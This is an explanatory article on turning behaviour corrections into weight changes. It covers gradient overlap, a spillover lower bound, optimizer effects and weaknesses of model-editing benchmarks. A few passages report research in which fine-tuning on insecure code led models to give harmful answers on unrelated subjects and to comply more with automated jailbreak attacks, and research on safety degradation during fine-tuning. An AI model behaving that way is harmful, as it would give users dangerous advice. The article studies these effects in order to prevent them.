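# Turning Corrections of a Model's Behavior into Weight Changes Without Unintended Side Effects

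## What does it mean to turn a correction into a weight change?

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation or an answer. Its developers often find outputs they want to change, such as a wrong fact, a stylistic habit that users dislike, or compliance with a request the model should refuse. A correction is a statement of what the model should output for certain inputs instead of its current output. It may be a set of examples, each pairing an input with the desired output, or a rule in ordinary language.

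A model's behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, so making a lasting change to the model itself means changing those numbers. The model has no list of rules that an engineer could edit one at a time. All of its behaviors share the same weights, so a change that fixes one behavior can disturb others.

### Weights and gradient steps

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and it builds an answer by picking one token at a time. Most of this computation is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of numbers, called matrices. The entries of these matrices are the weights, and even a small modern language model has billions of them.

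Training sets the weights through gradient steps. The developer first chooses a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the desired one. For text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. The gradient records, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

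new weight = old weight − η × (rate at which the loss rises with that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On the input (1, 1) the output is 2, but the developer wants 4. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is −2 for each weight, so a step with η = 0.1 raises both weights to 1.2 and the output to 2.4. Further steps bring both weights to 2 and the output to 4. They also raise the output on the input (1, 0) from 1 to 2. This is a side effect, an unintended change in behavior on inputs that the correction doesn't cover.

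Different behaviors also share weights in large models, though less visibly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron (one number in an intermediate layer) that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory. In the standard model, each feature, such as "is written in French", corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so when features outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap, and reading off one feature also picks up part of another. Shi and colleagues add that a neuron can respond to several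 features even when their directions are perpendicular, if those directions do not line up with the neurons. In either case, a single weight attached to such a neuron helps process both city names and date formats.

### The scope of a correction and the formal problem

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied corrections that a user states in a sentence. One of them asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet only, leaving out any explanation before or after it. The correction applies to some prompts and not to others:

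| Kind of input | Prompt | What the changed model should do |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Give code and nothing else |
| Near scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Answer as it did before |
| Out of scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Answer as it did before |

The scope of a correction is the set of inputs it is meant to apply to. A near-scope input is outside that set but resembles the inputs in it. The question about Julia is a near-scope input because it mentions Python and programming, but a bare code snippet would be a useless reply to it.

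A correction's scope usually extends well beyond its wording. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of correcting a model to say that the UK prime minister is Boris Johnson, which was true at the time. The scope includes rephrasings of the question of who the UK prime minister is. It also includes the question of which country Johnson is prime minister of, even though the answer is a country rather than a person.

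The problem can now be put exactly. Let θ stand for the weights of the base model, the model as it was before the correction, and let f_θ(x) be its output on input x. Let S be the scope and g(x) the desired output on an input in scope. The task is to find new weights θ′ such that

f_θ′(x) = g(x) for every x in S, and
f_θ′(x) = f_θ(x) for every other x.

*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) states the problem in nearly this form, for the simpler case where all inputs in scope share one target answer.

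Both S and g can be hard to pin down. Someone who asks why a Python function runs slowly has asked a specific Python coding question, but code alone may not answer it, and the written rule doesn't settle what the model should do. Factual corrections can have the same problem. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) consider an update stating that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both might now be American, Canadian, or from some third country, so the update doesn't determine what the changed model should answer when a user asks for Obama's nationality. Hase and colleagues conclude that an input-output pair alone often leaves the problem underdefined, because it includes no source, evidence or conversation that would help establish what the correction implies.

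### Why examples do not settle the result

Even when the scope is clear, the two conditions apply to every possible input, but a developer has only a finite list of examples. Many different settings of the weights would satisfy both conditions on those examples.

In the two-weight model, the correction requires only that w₁ + w₂ = 4. The settings (2, 2), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (10, −6) all satisfy it, but on the input (1, 0) they give 2, 3, 1 and 10. The examples don't determine which setting training produces. Gradient descent arrives at (2, 2) because it started from (1, 1) and moved both weights equally. A different start could have led to another point on the same line.

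D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, draw the same comparison with a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind it trained on. They ran experiments in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. In each field, changing an arbitrary choice such as the random seed barely changed the ordinary test score but altered behavior on inputs designed to probe the model in other ways.

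For corrections, the important arbitrary factor is the base model that fine-tuning starts from. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, isolated this factor in a small artificial setting. They trained 278 small models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, varying only the random seed, and then fine-tuned them all to give the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The median model scored 0.89 on new examples of that kind. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 on examples that mixed the two regions, and the models that failed there had fitted the original task as well as those that did better, so a developer who looked only at examples resembling the training data could not have told them apart.

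Language models show the effect too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter model on different documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. Both copies then received the same fine-tuning data, which expressed only the cheese preferences. Afterwards the first copy favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese data fitted either value, and the earlier training determined which one the model extended to new subjects. Such differences can also arise unintentionally. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some pretraining checkpoints behave measurably worse on unrelated questions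 and made others slightly safer.

More examples narrow the choice, particularly near-scope prompts paired with the base model's own answers, but no finite list removes it.

### Efficacy, generalization and locality

Researchers cannot check every input, so they test samples from three groups of inputs. Efficacy, which many papers call reliability, is how often the changed model gives the desired output on the inputs the developer used to make the change. Generalization is how often it does so on other inputs in scope, such as paraphrases. Locality, or specificity, is how closely the model's behavior outside the scope matches its behavior before the change. For the Python correction, a test of generalization would use coding questions not in the training data, and a test of locality would include both the Julia question and the Haitian one.

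A method can do very well on one criterion and fail another. Leaving the weights untouched gives perfect locality but no efficacy. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned selected layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, to change single facts, efficacy was 99.9 percent and generalization 97.5 percent. But only 1 percent of the unrelated predictions stayed the same. The plain average of the three figures is 66. *HoReN* (2026), a paper on editing, uses the geometric mean instead, which would be 21.5 for this result.

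Locality compares the changed model's answers with the base model's, not with the correct answers. If the base model gives the wrong date for the Haitian revolution and the changed model repeats it, locality is perfect. This follows from the formal problem, which requires the changed model to keep the old behavior outside the scope, whether that behavior was good or bad.

Counting identical answers also misses smaller movements. A finer measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they are equal. For distributions P and Q over possible answers y,

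KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) ).

Suppose the Julia question has two possible answers, and the base model gives "Python" a probability of 0.9 and "Julia" 0.1. After the correction, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.106 − 0.069, which is about 0.037 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). "Python" is still the likelier answer, so a test that compares only the top answers would show no change. Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives about 0.044 instead, because their order matters. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) defines locality as a small average KL divergence between the base and changed models on unrelated inputs.

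### The families of methods

Many weight settings can fit the same corrections, and the main methods differ in how they select one. Supervised fine-tuning continues ordinary training with gradient steps that raise the probability of the example answers. In its plain form it can change every weight, and its loss covers only the examples. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in W. Distillation trains the model to reproduce a teacher model's output, often by matching the whole distribution over next tokens. In context distillation, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the teacher is the same model with extra text in its prompt, and training reduces the KL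 divergence between its answers with and without that text. A direct weight edit calculates the change to chosen matrices by formula. ROME, one of the methods that Yao and colleagues compared, locates the part of the network that matters for a fact, then solves a least-squares problem with the new fact as an exact constraint. Constrained optimization includes the protection of other behavior in the problem itself. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) minimizes the loss on the corrections while limiting how far the loss on a reference dataset may move. Its algorithm approximates this by removing from each step the directions to which the reference loss is most sensitive.

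These families overlap. Stephan and colleagues, for instance, fine-tune with a low-rank adapter and add a loss term that penalizes the model for changing its answers where the correction doesn't apply.

### Prompts as the alternative

A developer can also leave the weights alone and put the correction into the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the user's question. This takes effect at once and needs no training data, and deleting the correction restores the base model's behavior exactly.

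A prompt can still have side effects. Stephan and colleagues put 100 corrections, one at a time, in the prompt of a seven-billion-parameter model and told it to apply each only where relevant. Where a correction applied, the model's answers followed it better than the base model's by 0.68, on a scale with a maximum of 1. But its behavior also shifted by 0.50 on prompts outside the correction's scope, including closely related ones, where 0 means no change. Asking the model to reason first about whether the correction applied reduced this unwanted shift to 0.25, but also reduced the improvement in adherence to 0.40. Their training method improved adherence by 0.56 with an unwanted shift of 0.15. The model dates from 2023, and stronger models may well apply a conditional instruction more selectively. A prompt can also have too little effect, since Mitchell and colleagues note that a model's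 predictions do not always change to reflect what the prompt contains.

The other reasons for changing the weights are the practical drawbacks of keeping corrections in the prompt. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, point out that information in a prompt is lost when the context resets, and that a long system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) adds computation and delay to every request. Corrections also accumulate, and Stephan and colleagues observe that a longer list makes it harder to identify which corrections apply to a given question. Charakorn and colleagues name safety and alignment instructions as prime candidates for moving into the weights, since these must otherwise stay in the context window for as long as the model is in use.

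## Why does correcting one behavior change others?

A correction changes weights that other behaviors also use, so it can change those behaviors too. The size of these side effects depends on how strongly each output responds to each weight, and in which direction. For a small weight change, a short calculation gives a good estimate of them.

### How a step on one input moves another

Let f(x) be the model's output on input x, and suppose for now that it is a single number. Its gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast f(x) rises with each weight. If the weights change by a small amount Δ, also a list with one entry per weight, then the output on any other input x′ changes by approximately

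∇f(x′) · Δ

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

A gradient step on the corrected input x changes the weights by Δ = −η × e × ∇f(x). Here η is the learning rate and e is the rate at which the loss rises with the output. With half the squared error as the loss, e is the current output minus the desired one. Putting this Δ into the first expression gives

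change in f(x′) ≈ −η × e × ( ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x) )

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) derive essentially this formula in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The factors η and e are the same for every x′, so the effect varies between inputs only because the inner product of the two gradients varies. If the inner product is positive, the output on x′ moves in the same direction as the corrected output, and if it is negative, in the opposite direction. If it is zero, the step leaves f(x′) almost unchanged.

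*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives a version of the formula for a language model's probabilities for the first token of an answer. In this version, the inner product becomes a table that relates every token's score on x′ to every token's score on x. There are two additional factors. One is the gap between the model's current probabilities on x and the desired token, and the other converts score changes on x′ into changes in log-probability. The formula is accurate only for small steps because its error grows with the square of the learning rate.

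This calculation does not include the scope of the correction. The model's answer to a paraphrase of the corrected question improves because the paraphrase's gradient resembles the original's, and its answer to a similar question just outside the scope can get worse for the same reason. A method that removed all such resemblance between gradients would prevent generalization as well as side effects.

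### A worked example with two weights

In the model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself. Suppose the correction must raise the output on (1, 1) by 1. Any weight change (a, b) with a + b = 1 does this, and the table compares three of them.

| Weight change | Length of the change | Shift on (1, 1) | Shift on (1, 0) | Shift on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
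| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.91 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Gradient descent arrives at (0.5, 0.5), which is also the shortest change that makes the correction.

The shortest change is not always the most local one. If the developer cares only about side effects on the input (1, 0), the change (0, 1) is ideal because it leaves that output unchanged, even though it is longer and shifts the output on (0, 1) by 1. If instead 90% of the other inputs are (1, 0) and the rest are (0, 1), the average squared shift is 0.25 for the shortest change, 0.10 for (0, 1) and 0.09 for (0.1, 0.9), the lowest possible. A developer therefore has to know which inputs matter, and how often they occur, before calling one change more local than another.

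No change that makes the correction can keep the outputs for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) fixed. The corrected input is their sum, so their shifts must add up to 1. In a larger model, the same problem arises, to first order, whenever the gradient for the corrected input is a linear combination of the gradients for the protected inputs. Methods that project each step away from protected directions must therefore leave some directions unprotected.

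### A lower bound on spillover

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to nonlinear models. It proves a lower bound on how much gradient descent changes a model's outputs on other inputs when it fits a few new examples. The result uses three definitions.

The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of all weight changes formed by scaling and adding the base model's gradients on the fine-tuning examples. With m examples and a single-number output, it has at most m dimensions, while the space of all weight changes has one dimension per weight. In the two-weight model with one example, the tangent space is the line through the origin and (1, 1).

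The population tangent kernel is a matrix K that describes how sensitive the model's behavior on a chosen population of evaluation inputs is to weight changes. It is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over that population. If v is a direction of length 1, then vᵀKv is, to first order, the average squared change in output when the weights move by v. For the mix of nine (1, 0) inputs to one (0, 1) input, K has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

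Tangent-space overlap, written γ, combines the two. Its square is the smallest value of vᵀKv among all directions v of length 1 in the fine-tuning tangent space. If γ is well above zero, then at least at the start of fine-tuning, every available direction also changes the evaluation outputs. In the two-weight example, fine-tuning has only one available direction, (0.71, 0.71), so γ² is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

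Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in output over the evaluation population. Leaving out a factor for the scale of the outputs, their theorem is

spillover ≥ c × ( γ × ‖r‖ / σ )²

where ‖r‖ is the length of the list of initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, σ is the most that a weight change of length 1 can move the outputs on those examples, and c is a constant. A bigger correction or a bigger overlap raises the minimum. In the two-weight example ‖r‖ = 1 and σ = √2, so the squared term is 0.25. The actual spillover is half of 0.25, so the bound is exact there with c = ½.

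The proof has six steps.

1. Each gradient step is a combination of the gradients on the fine-tuning examples, so the weights begin by moving inside the fine-tuning tangent space.
2. If the initial errors are small and the gradients change slowly as the weights move, the errors shrink geometrically and the weights settle close to where they started. Theorists call this lazy training.
3. The weights still have to move some minimum distance. Near the base model, one unit of movement changes the fine-tuning outputs by at most 2σ, so removing errors of size ‖r‖ takes a movement of at least ‖r‖/2σ.
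4. The gradients drift as the weights move, and part of the movement leaves the original tangent space. That part is at most proportional to ‖r‖², so when the errors are small, a movement of at least ‖r‖/4σ remains inside.
5. By the definition of overlap, movement inside the space changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ times its length, as a root mean square.
6. The model's nonlinearity adds an error to this estimate. Its mean square is at most proportional to the fourth power of the movement, and the small-error condition keeps it below the main term.

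Theorists normally use lazy training to show that training succeeds. Here it gives a lower bound on side effects, because weights that barely leave the tangent space cannot avoid them. Step 3 also explains why a small weight change can still affect other behaviors. The weights must move at least a certain distance to make the correction, and because of the overlap, moving that far changes other behaviors too.

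The theorem describes the solution gradient descent reaches. It doesn't rule out a different weight change that has the same effect on the examples with less spillover. If all the evaluation inputs are (1, 0), γ² in the two-weight model is still 0.5 and gradient descent still shifts their output by 0.5, but the change (0, 1) would make the correction without changing their output. Awasthi and colleagues' claim that spillover is unavoidable applies to plain fine-tuning under their conditions, and they name methods that deliberately break the overlap as one way to avoid spillover.

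### Overlap and distance in experiments

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on a linear model, a two-layer network, and a model with one attention layer (the component that lets a language model relate tokens to each other) followed by a small network. Each input was a sequence of five tokens, and each token was a list of 80 random numbers. They trained each model on 5,000 inputs, half from population A and half from population B. Then they changed the desired outputs for a few inputs from A, fine-tuned the model on those inputs for 50 steps, and measured how much the outputs on B had changed. They repeated each condition 40 times.

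In the first experiment, the tokens of A and B lay near two six-dimensional subspaces that shared between zero and six directions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average squared change on B rose as the subspaces shared more directions, from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. The measured tangent-space overlap also rose. When all six directions are shared, A and B are the same population, so a developer would normally call the change on B generalization. It still counts as spillover here, because the definition covers any change on the chosen population, wanted or unwanted.

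A correction can change a model's outputs even on inputs far from the fine-tuning examples. To test whether a correction simply affects nearby inputs, the researchers gave A and B the same center but spread B out more and more widely. As inputs from B moved farther from the fine-tuning examples, their outputs changed more. This partly reflects scale, because in a linear model doubling an input doubles any change in its output.

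The first experiment is better evidence against distance as the explanation, although Awasthi and colleagues don't present it that way. Both populations are centered on zero with a fixed spread, so the average squared distance between an input from A and one from B doesn't depend on how many directions the populations share. Spillover in the linear model still rose about 60-fold as the number of shared directions increased.

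They also fine-tuned on 100 examples with a penalty for moving the weights away from the base model. In the attention model, the weights moved much less, but spillover remained large where overlap was large. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* also reports that how far the weights move is a poor guide to lost ability, because models that moved comparable distances performed very differently on broad tasks.

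### The limits of the theorem

The theorem assumes squared error. The usual loss for text is the negative log-probability, which never reaches zero at finite weights because the probability never reaches exactly 1. The step of the proof in which training removes the errors completely therefore doesn't apply to this loss as it stands. Awasthi and colleagues expect the argument to extend to other fine-tuning algorithms that keep the weights close to the base model and meet the remaining conditions, but they prove it only for gradient descent.

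The choice of optimizer can also affect which other outputs a correction changes. Developers commonly train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam behaves roughly like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose a correction must raise the two-weight model's output on (1, 0.1) by 1. Gradient descent changes the weights by about (0.99, 0.10), which shifts the output on (0, 1) by 0.10. The sign method changes both weights by 0.91, which shifts that output by 0.91. The experiments of Awasthi and colleagues used Adam and still showed the predicted pattern, which suggests that the relation holds more broadly than the proof establishes.

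The bound can also weaken as the developer adds examples. Each new example can add a direction to the tangent space, and γ depends on the least sensitive direction in it, so γ can only fall or stay the same. The actual spillover doesn't necessarily fall with it. Suppose the evaluation inputs are all (1, 0), and the developer adds a second fine-tuning example requiring the output on (0, 1) to stay the same. The tangent space then includes the direction (0, 1), which has no effect on the output for (1, 0), so γ and the bound drop to zero. But the only weight change that satisfies both examples is (1, 0), which shifts the evaluation output by 1, twice as much as before.

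This limitation is serious for language models. The dimension of the tangent space can be as large as the number of examples times the number of output values, and a language model has one output value for every token in its vocabulary at every position of an answer. Even a short list of corrections could include a direction that barely affects other behavior, in which case the theorem would guarantee very little.

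Whether fine-tuned language models stay close enough to the base model for a first-order account to hold is partly an empirical question. Across 14 language tasks, Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning often followed the first-order prediction when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, though not on every task. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a pull toward the original weights and compared each fine-tuned model with its linear approximation. For a 125-million-weight model judging whether sentences are grammatical, the KL divergence between the model and its approximation was 0.21 without the pull and 0.11 with the strongest pull, which also cut accuracy from about 80 to 75 percent. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports negligible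 first-order error in models of 7 to 34 billion weights, but it covers only two simple tasks, so results could well differ for long training on varied instructions.

Low overlap at the start doesn't guarantee safety either. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) analyzes fine-tuning whose first steps are nearly perpendicular to the weight directions that a model's safe behavior depends on. The gradient changes as the weights move, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can turn later steps toward those directions, so a developer who checked only the first gradient would miss the damage. Under the paper's assumptions, movement into those directions grows with the square of training time, and the resulting damage grows with the fourth power.

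Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets and computed how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, higher overlap usually came with more harmful answers, except for one dataset of ordinary-looking instructions. With low-rank adapters, the relation was unclear. They did not measure the curvature effect itself, which would take too much computation for models of this size.

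### Gradient overlap in language models

Several studies have tested the simpler part of the account, that behaviors with similar gradients tend to change together. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B and measured how well related facts that should change as a result were updated. Before each edit, they computed the cosine similarity (the inner product divided by the product of the lengths) between the gradients for the edited and related facts. This similarity correlated with how well the edit updated the related fact, with a coefficient as high as 0.85.

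In some of their cases, gradient similarity matched meaning poorly. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated sentences were very similar. In a Chinese–English model, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages were nearly perpendicular, and edits made in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other.

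Qin and colleagues' evidence is much weaker for side effects. They found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in the model's answer on facts that should have stayed the same. They also used direct weight edits, which don't follow a plain gradient step, and they describe their findings as correlations only. One possible complication is that some answers are easier to disturb than others. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) describes a forecaster that predicts which earlier examples a model will get wrong after a correction. It uses the inner product of learned summaries of the corrected example and the earlier one, plus a separate term for how often the earlier example is forgotten regardless of the correction.

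Better evidence on side effects comes from training on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) took two models that had changed in this way and compared the gradients of their harmful answers to non-coding questions with the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar but secure ones. A randomly chosen insecure example was more aligned with the harmful answers than a randomly chosen secure one 60 percent of the time in a Qwen model and 87 percent of the time in a Mistral model. Chance would give 50 percent. Code and harmful advice have almost no text in common, so comparing their wording would not have revealed the link.

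Reddy and colleagues also took a general fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples, removed the 20 percent whose gradients aligned most with unsafe responses, and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. An automated attack designed to make models comply with harmful requests succeeded up to 22 percent less often than after training on the full set. Filtering with a language model that judged each example's text worked less well. The experiment is closer to a causal test than a correlation because changing which gradients entered training changed the side effect.

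These studies use average similarity between examples, or between a weight change and a set of sensitive directions. The theorem's γ is a worst case over every combination of the fine-tuning gradients, and it is much harder to estimate in a model with billions of weights. Awasthi and colleagues ran no experiments on language models. They offer overlap as a plausible explanation for broad changes after narrow fine-tuning, but it still needs testing in those models.

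## How are side effects measured, and what do the measures miss?

Most published tests of side effects come from research on editing single facts. In these tests, the changed model answers short questions that each have one expected answer. A model can score as nearly unchanged even when many of its answers have shifted, because the score depends on the choice of questions and the grading method.

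### The usual editing tests

Two datasets are standard in this research, zsRE and CounterFact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used zsRE and built CounterFact for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of factual questions with short answers. They used 10,000 zsRE records, each containing a fact to edit, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact.

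Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records specifies an edit to a false statement that the model initially assigns a low probability, so a high score reflects a real change. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) gives an example in which the edit moves the workplace of the soprano Selma Kurz from Vienna to London. The record also includes paraphrases, such as "Selma Kurz took up work in", and neighborhood prompts, which are near-scope inputs about other people for whom Vienna is the right answer, such as "Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked in the city of".

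| Criterion | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The new answer is the model's top prediction for the edited fact | The new answer ("London") is more probable than the old one ("Vienna") |
| Generalization | The same, for the paraphrase | The same, for the paraphrases |
| Locality | The model predicts the correct answer to the unrelated question | On neighborhood prompts, "Vienna" is still more probable than "London" |

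The measured damage from an edit depends heavily on the choice of locality questions. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, scored 24.2 percent on zsRE's unrelated questions before any editing and between 23.2 and 24.9 percent after edits by seven different methods. On CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, fine-tuning a single layer reduced its score from 78.1 to 40.4 percent, although fine-tuning had lowered its zsRE score by only one point. Meng and colleagues conclude that zsRE's locality score is not a sensitive measure of damage. Its questions come from a huge range of facts, while an edit is most likely to disturb facts about subjects similar to the edited one.

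*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) made the neighborhood prompts harder by putting the edited statement in front of each one. The Leibniz prompt would become "Selma Kurz was employed in London. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked in the city of". A model that overuses "London" after the edit is more likely to fail this version.

Other tests compare the edited model with the base model instead of with the correct answer, but their scores can be insensitive too. *CounterMoral* (2026) describes edits to moral judgments, such as changing "neglecting duties demonstrates irresponsibility" to "neglecting duties demonstrates autonomy". In its comparisons, the locality score from EasyEdit, a common model-editing library, was always identical, so it couldn't distinguish between editing methods.

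### Teacher forcing

Many of these scores rely on teacher forcing. The tester gives the model the question and the correct answer, and checks at each position whether the model would have predicted the next correct token. Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and each name is one token. A model that would answer "Albert Einstein" on its own gets the first token wrong. But the tester then supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to predict, so the model still scores two out of three.

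Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this and other testing habits inflate the results. They built a dataset called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing question-answering datasets, and also used zsRE and CounterFact. They tested six editing methods on models with seven or eight billion weights, restoring the original model before each edit. From QAEdit they used only questions the model had answered wrongly, so each of those edits corrected a real error.

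The edited models were scored in two ways. The usual test presented the bare question, used teacher forcing, cut the answer off at the length of the correct one and gave credit for each matching token. The more realistic test put a short instruction before the question, let the model write its own answer until it stopped, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answer right or wrong. Average efficacy was lower on the realistic test, falling from 95.6 to 38.9 percent on QAEdit, from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on zsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact. The large falls on zsRE and CounterFact, the two older datasets, show that harder questions in QAEdit were not the main cause.

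Teacher forcing accounts for only part of the fall. Yang and colleagues also varied the features of the test separately, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged as a sequence in which each row adds one change to the test in the row above:

| Test | Fine-tuning (FT-M) | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 90.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
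| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 59.2 |
| Judge model instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 10.8 |

FT-M fine-tunes a selected part of the model, and WISE keeps edits in a separate memory. For all three methods, the biggest drop came when the model could write past the length of the correct answer. Many models gave the right answer and then kept writing. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times, and another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when asked about April Fools' Day. The judge is instructed to count a repeated answer as wrong, so some of these failures are correct answers followed by extra text. Users would still notice the extra text, but a test that cuts answers short doesn't detect it.

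Locality scores also fell under the realistic test. When Llama-3-8B was given single edits from QAEdit, FT-M's score dropped from 91.7 percent under the usual test to 61.0 percent under the realistic one, and ROME's dropped from 98.2 to 92.0 percent. After 1,000 edits in a row, efficacy averaged 9.3 percent and locality 21.3 percent across all methods and models. Most of that locality came from GRACE, which stores corrections outside the original weights. It scored 100 percent on locality, while no other method scored above about 20 percent, but its efficacy was at most 2.2 percent.

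Teacher forcing remains in use. *KLOD* (2026), a paper on an editing method from August 2026, reports token-level accuracy under the traditional EasyEdit protocol.

### Comparing answers with a ground truth

A locality score should show whether the edited model behaves like the base model. Scores that compare the edited model's answers with the dataset's correct answers can measure something else, as Liu, Xu and colleagues showed in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (January 2026). They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions and had another model judge whether each reply agreed with the dataset. Only about 33 percent did, so for the remaining questions an edit had no correct answer to preserve.

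Under teacher forcing, the unedited model scored about the same whether or not it agreed with the dataset, predicting 40.6 percent of the answer tokens where it did and 37.6 percent where it didn't. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the answers. After "Massachusetts", for instance, a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Requiring an exact match doesn't solve the problem, because it marks "MIT" as wrong. Even where the model agreed with the dataset, its reply matched the expected wording only 0.5 percent of the time.

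CounterFact's comparison of two answers has the opposite fault: it is too easy to pass. Suppose the base model completes the Leibniz prompt with "Vienna" with probability 0.30 and "London" with probability 0.05. After an edit, these fall to 0.04 and 0.03, and most of the remaining probability is on "Paris". The model would now answer "Paris", but the test counts the fact as preserved because "Vienna" is still more probable than "London".

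Liu and colleagues edited 2,000 facts at once with MEMIT, an extension of ROME to many facts. MEMIT has a setting that controls how strongly it protects other knowledge, and they varied it by a factor of 10,000. They then compared the usual scores with two measures that can be computed without a correct answer. One is the KL divergence between the base and edited models' predictions for the first token of the reply. The other is the overlap between the two models' most probable tokens. When only the top token is counted, this is the share of questions on which the two models have the same top token.

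| Dataset and measure | Unedited | Strongest protection | Weakest protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, old answer beats new (%) | 89.3 | 89.7 | 87.1 |
| CounterFact, same top token (%) | 100 | 95.4 | 74.1 |
| CounterFact, KL divergence | 0 | 0.015 | 0.552 |
| zsRE, correct tokens under teacher forcing (%) | 38.5 | 39.4 | 42.9 |
| zsRE, same top token (%) | 100 | 82.6 | 29.4 |
| zsRE, KL divergence | 0 | 0.046 | 1.032 |

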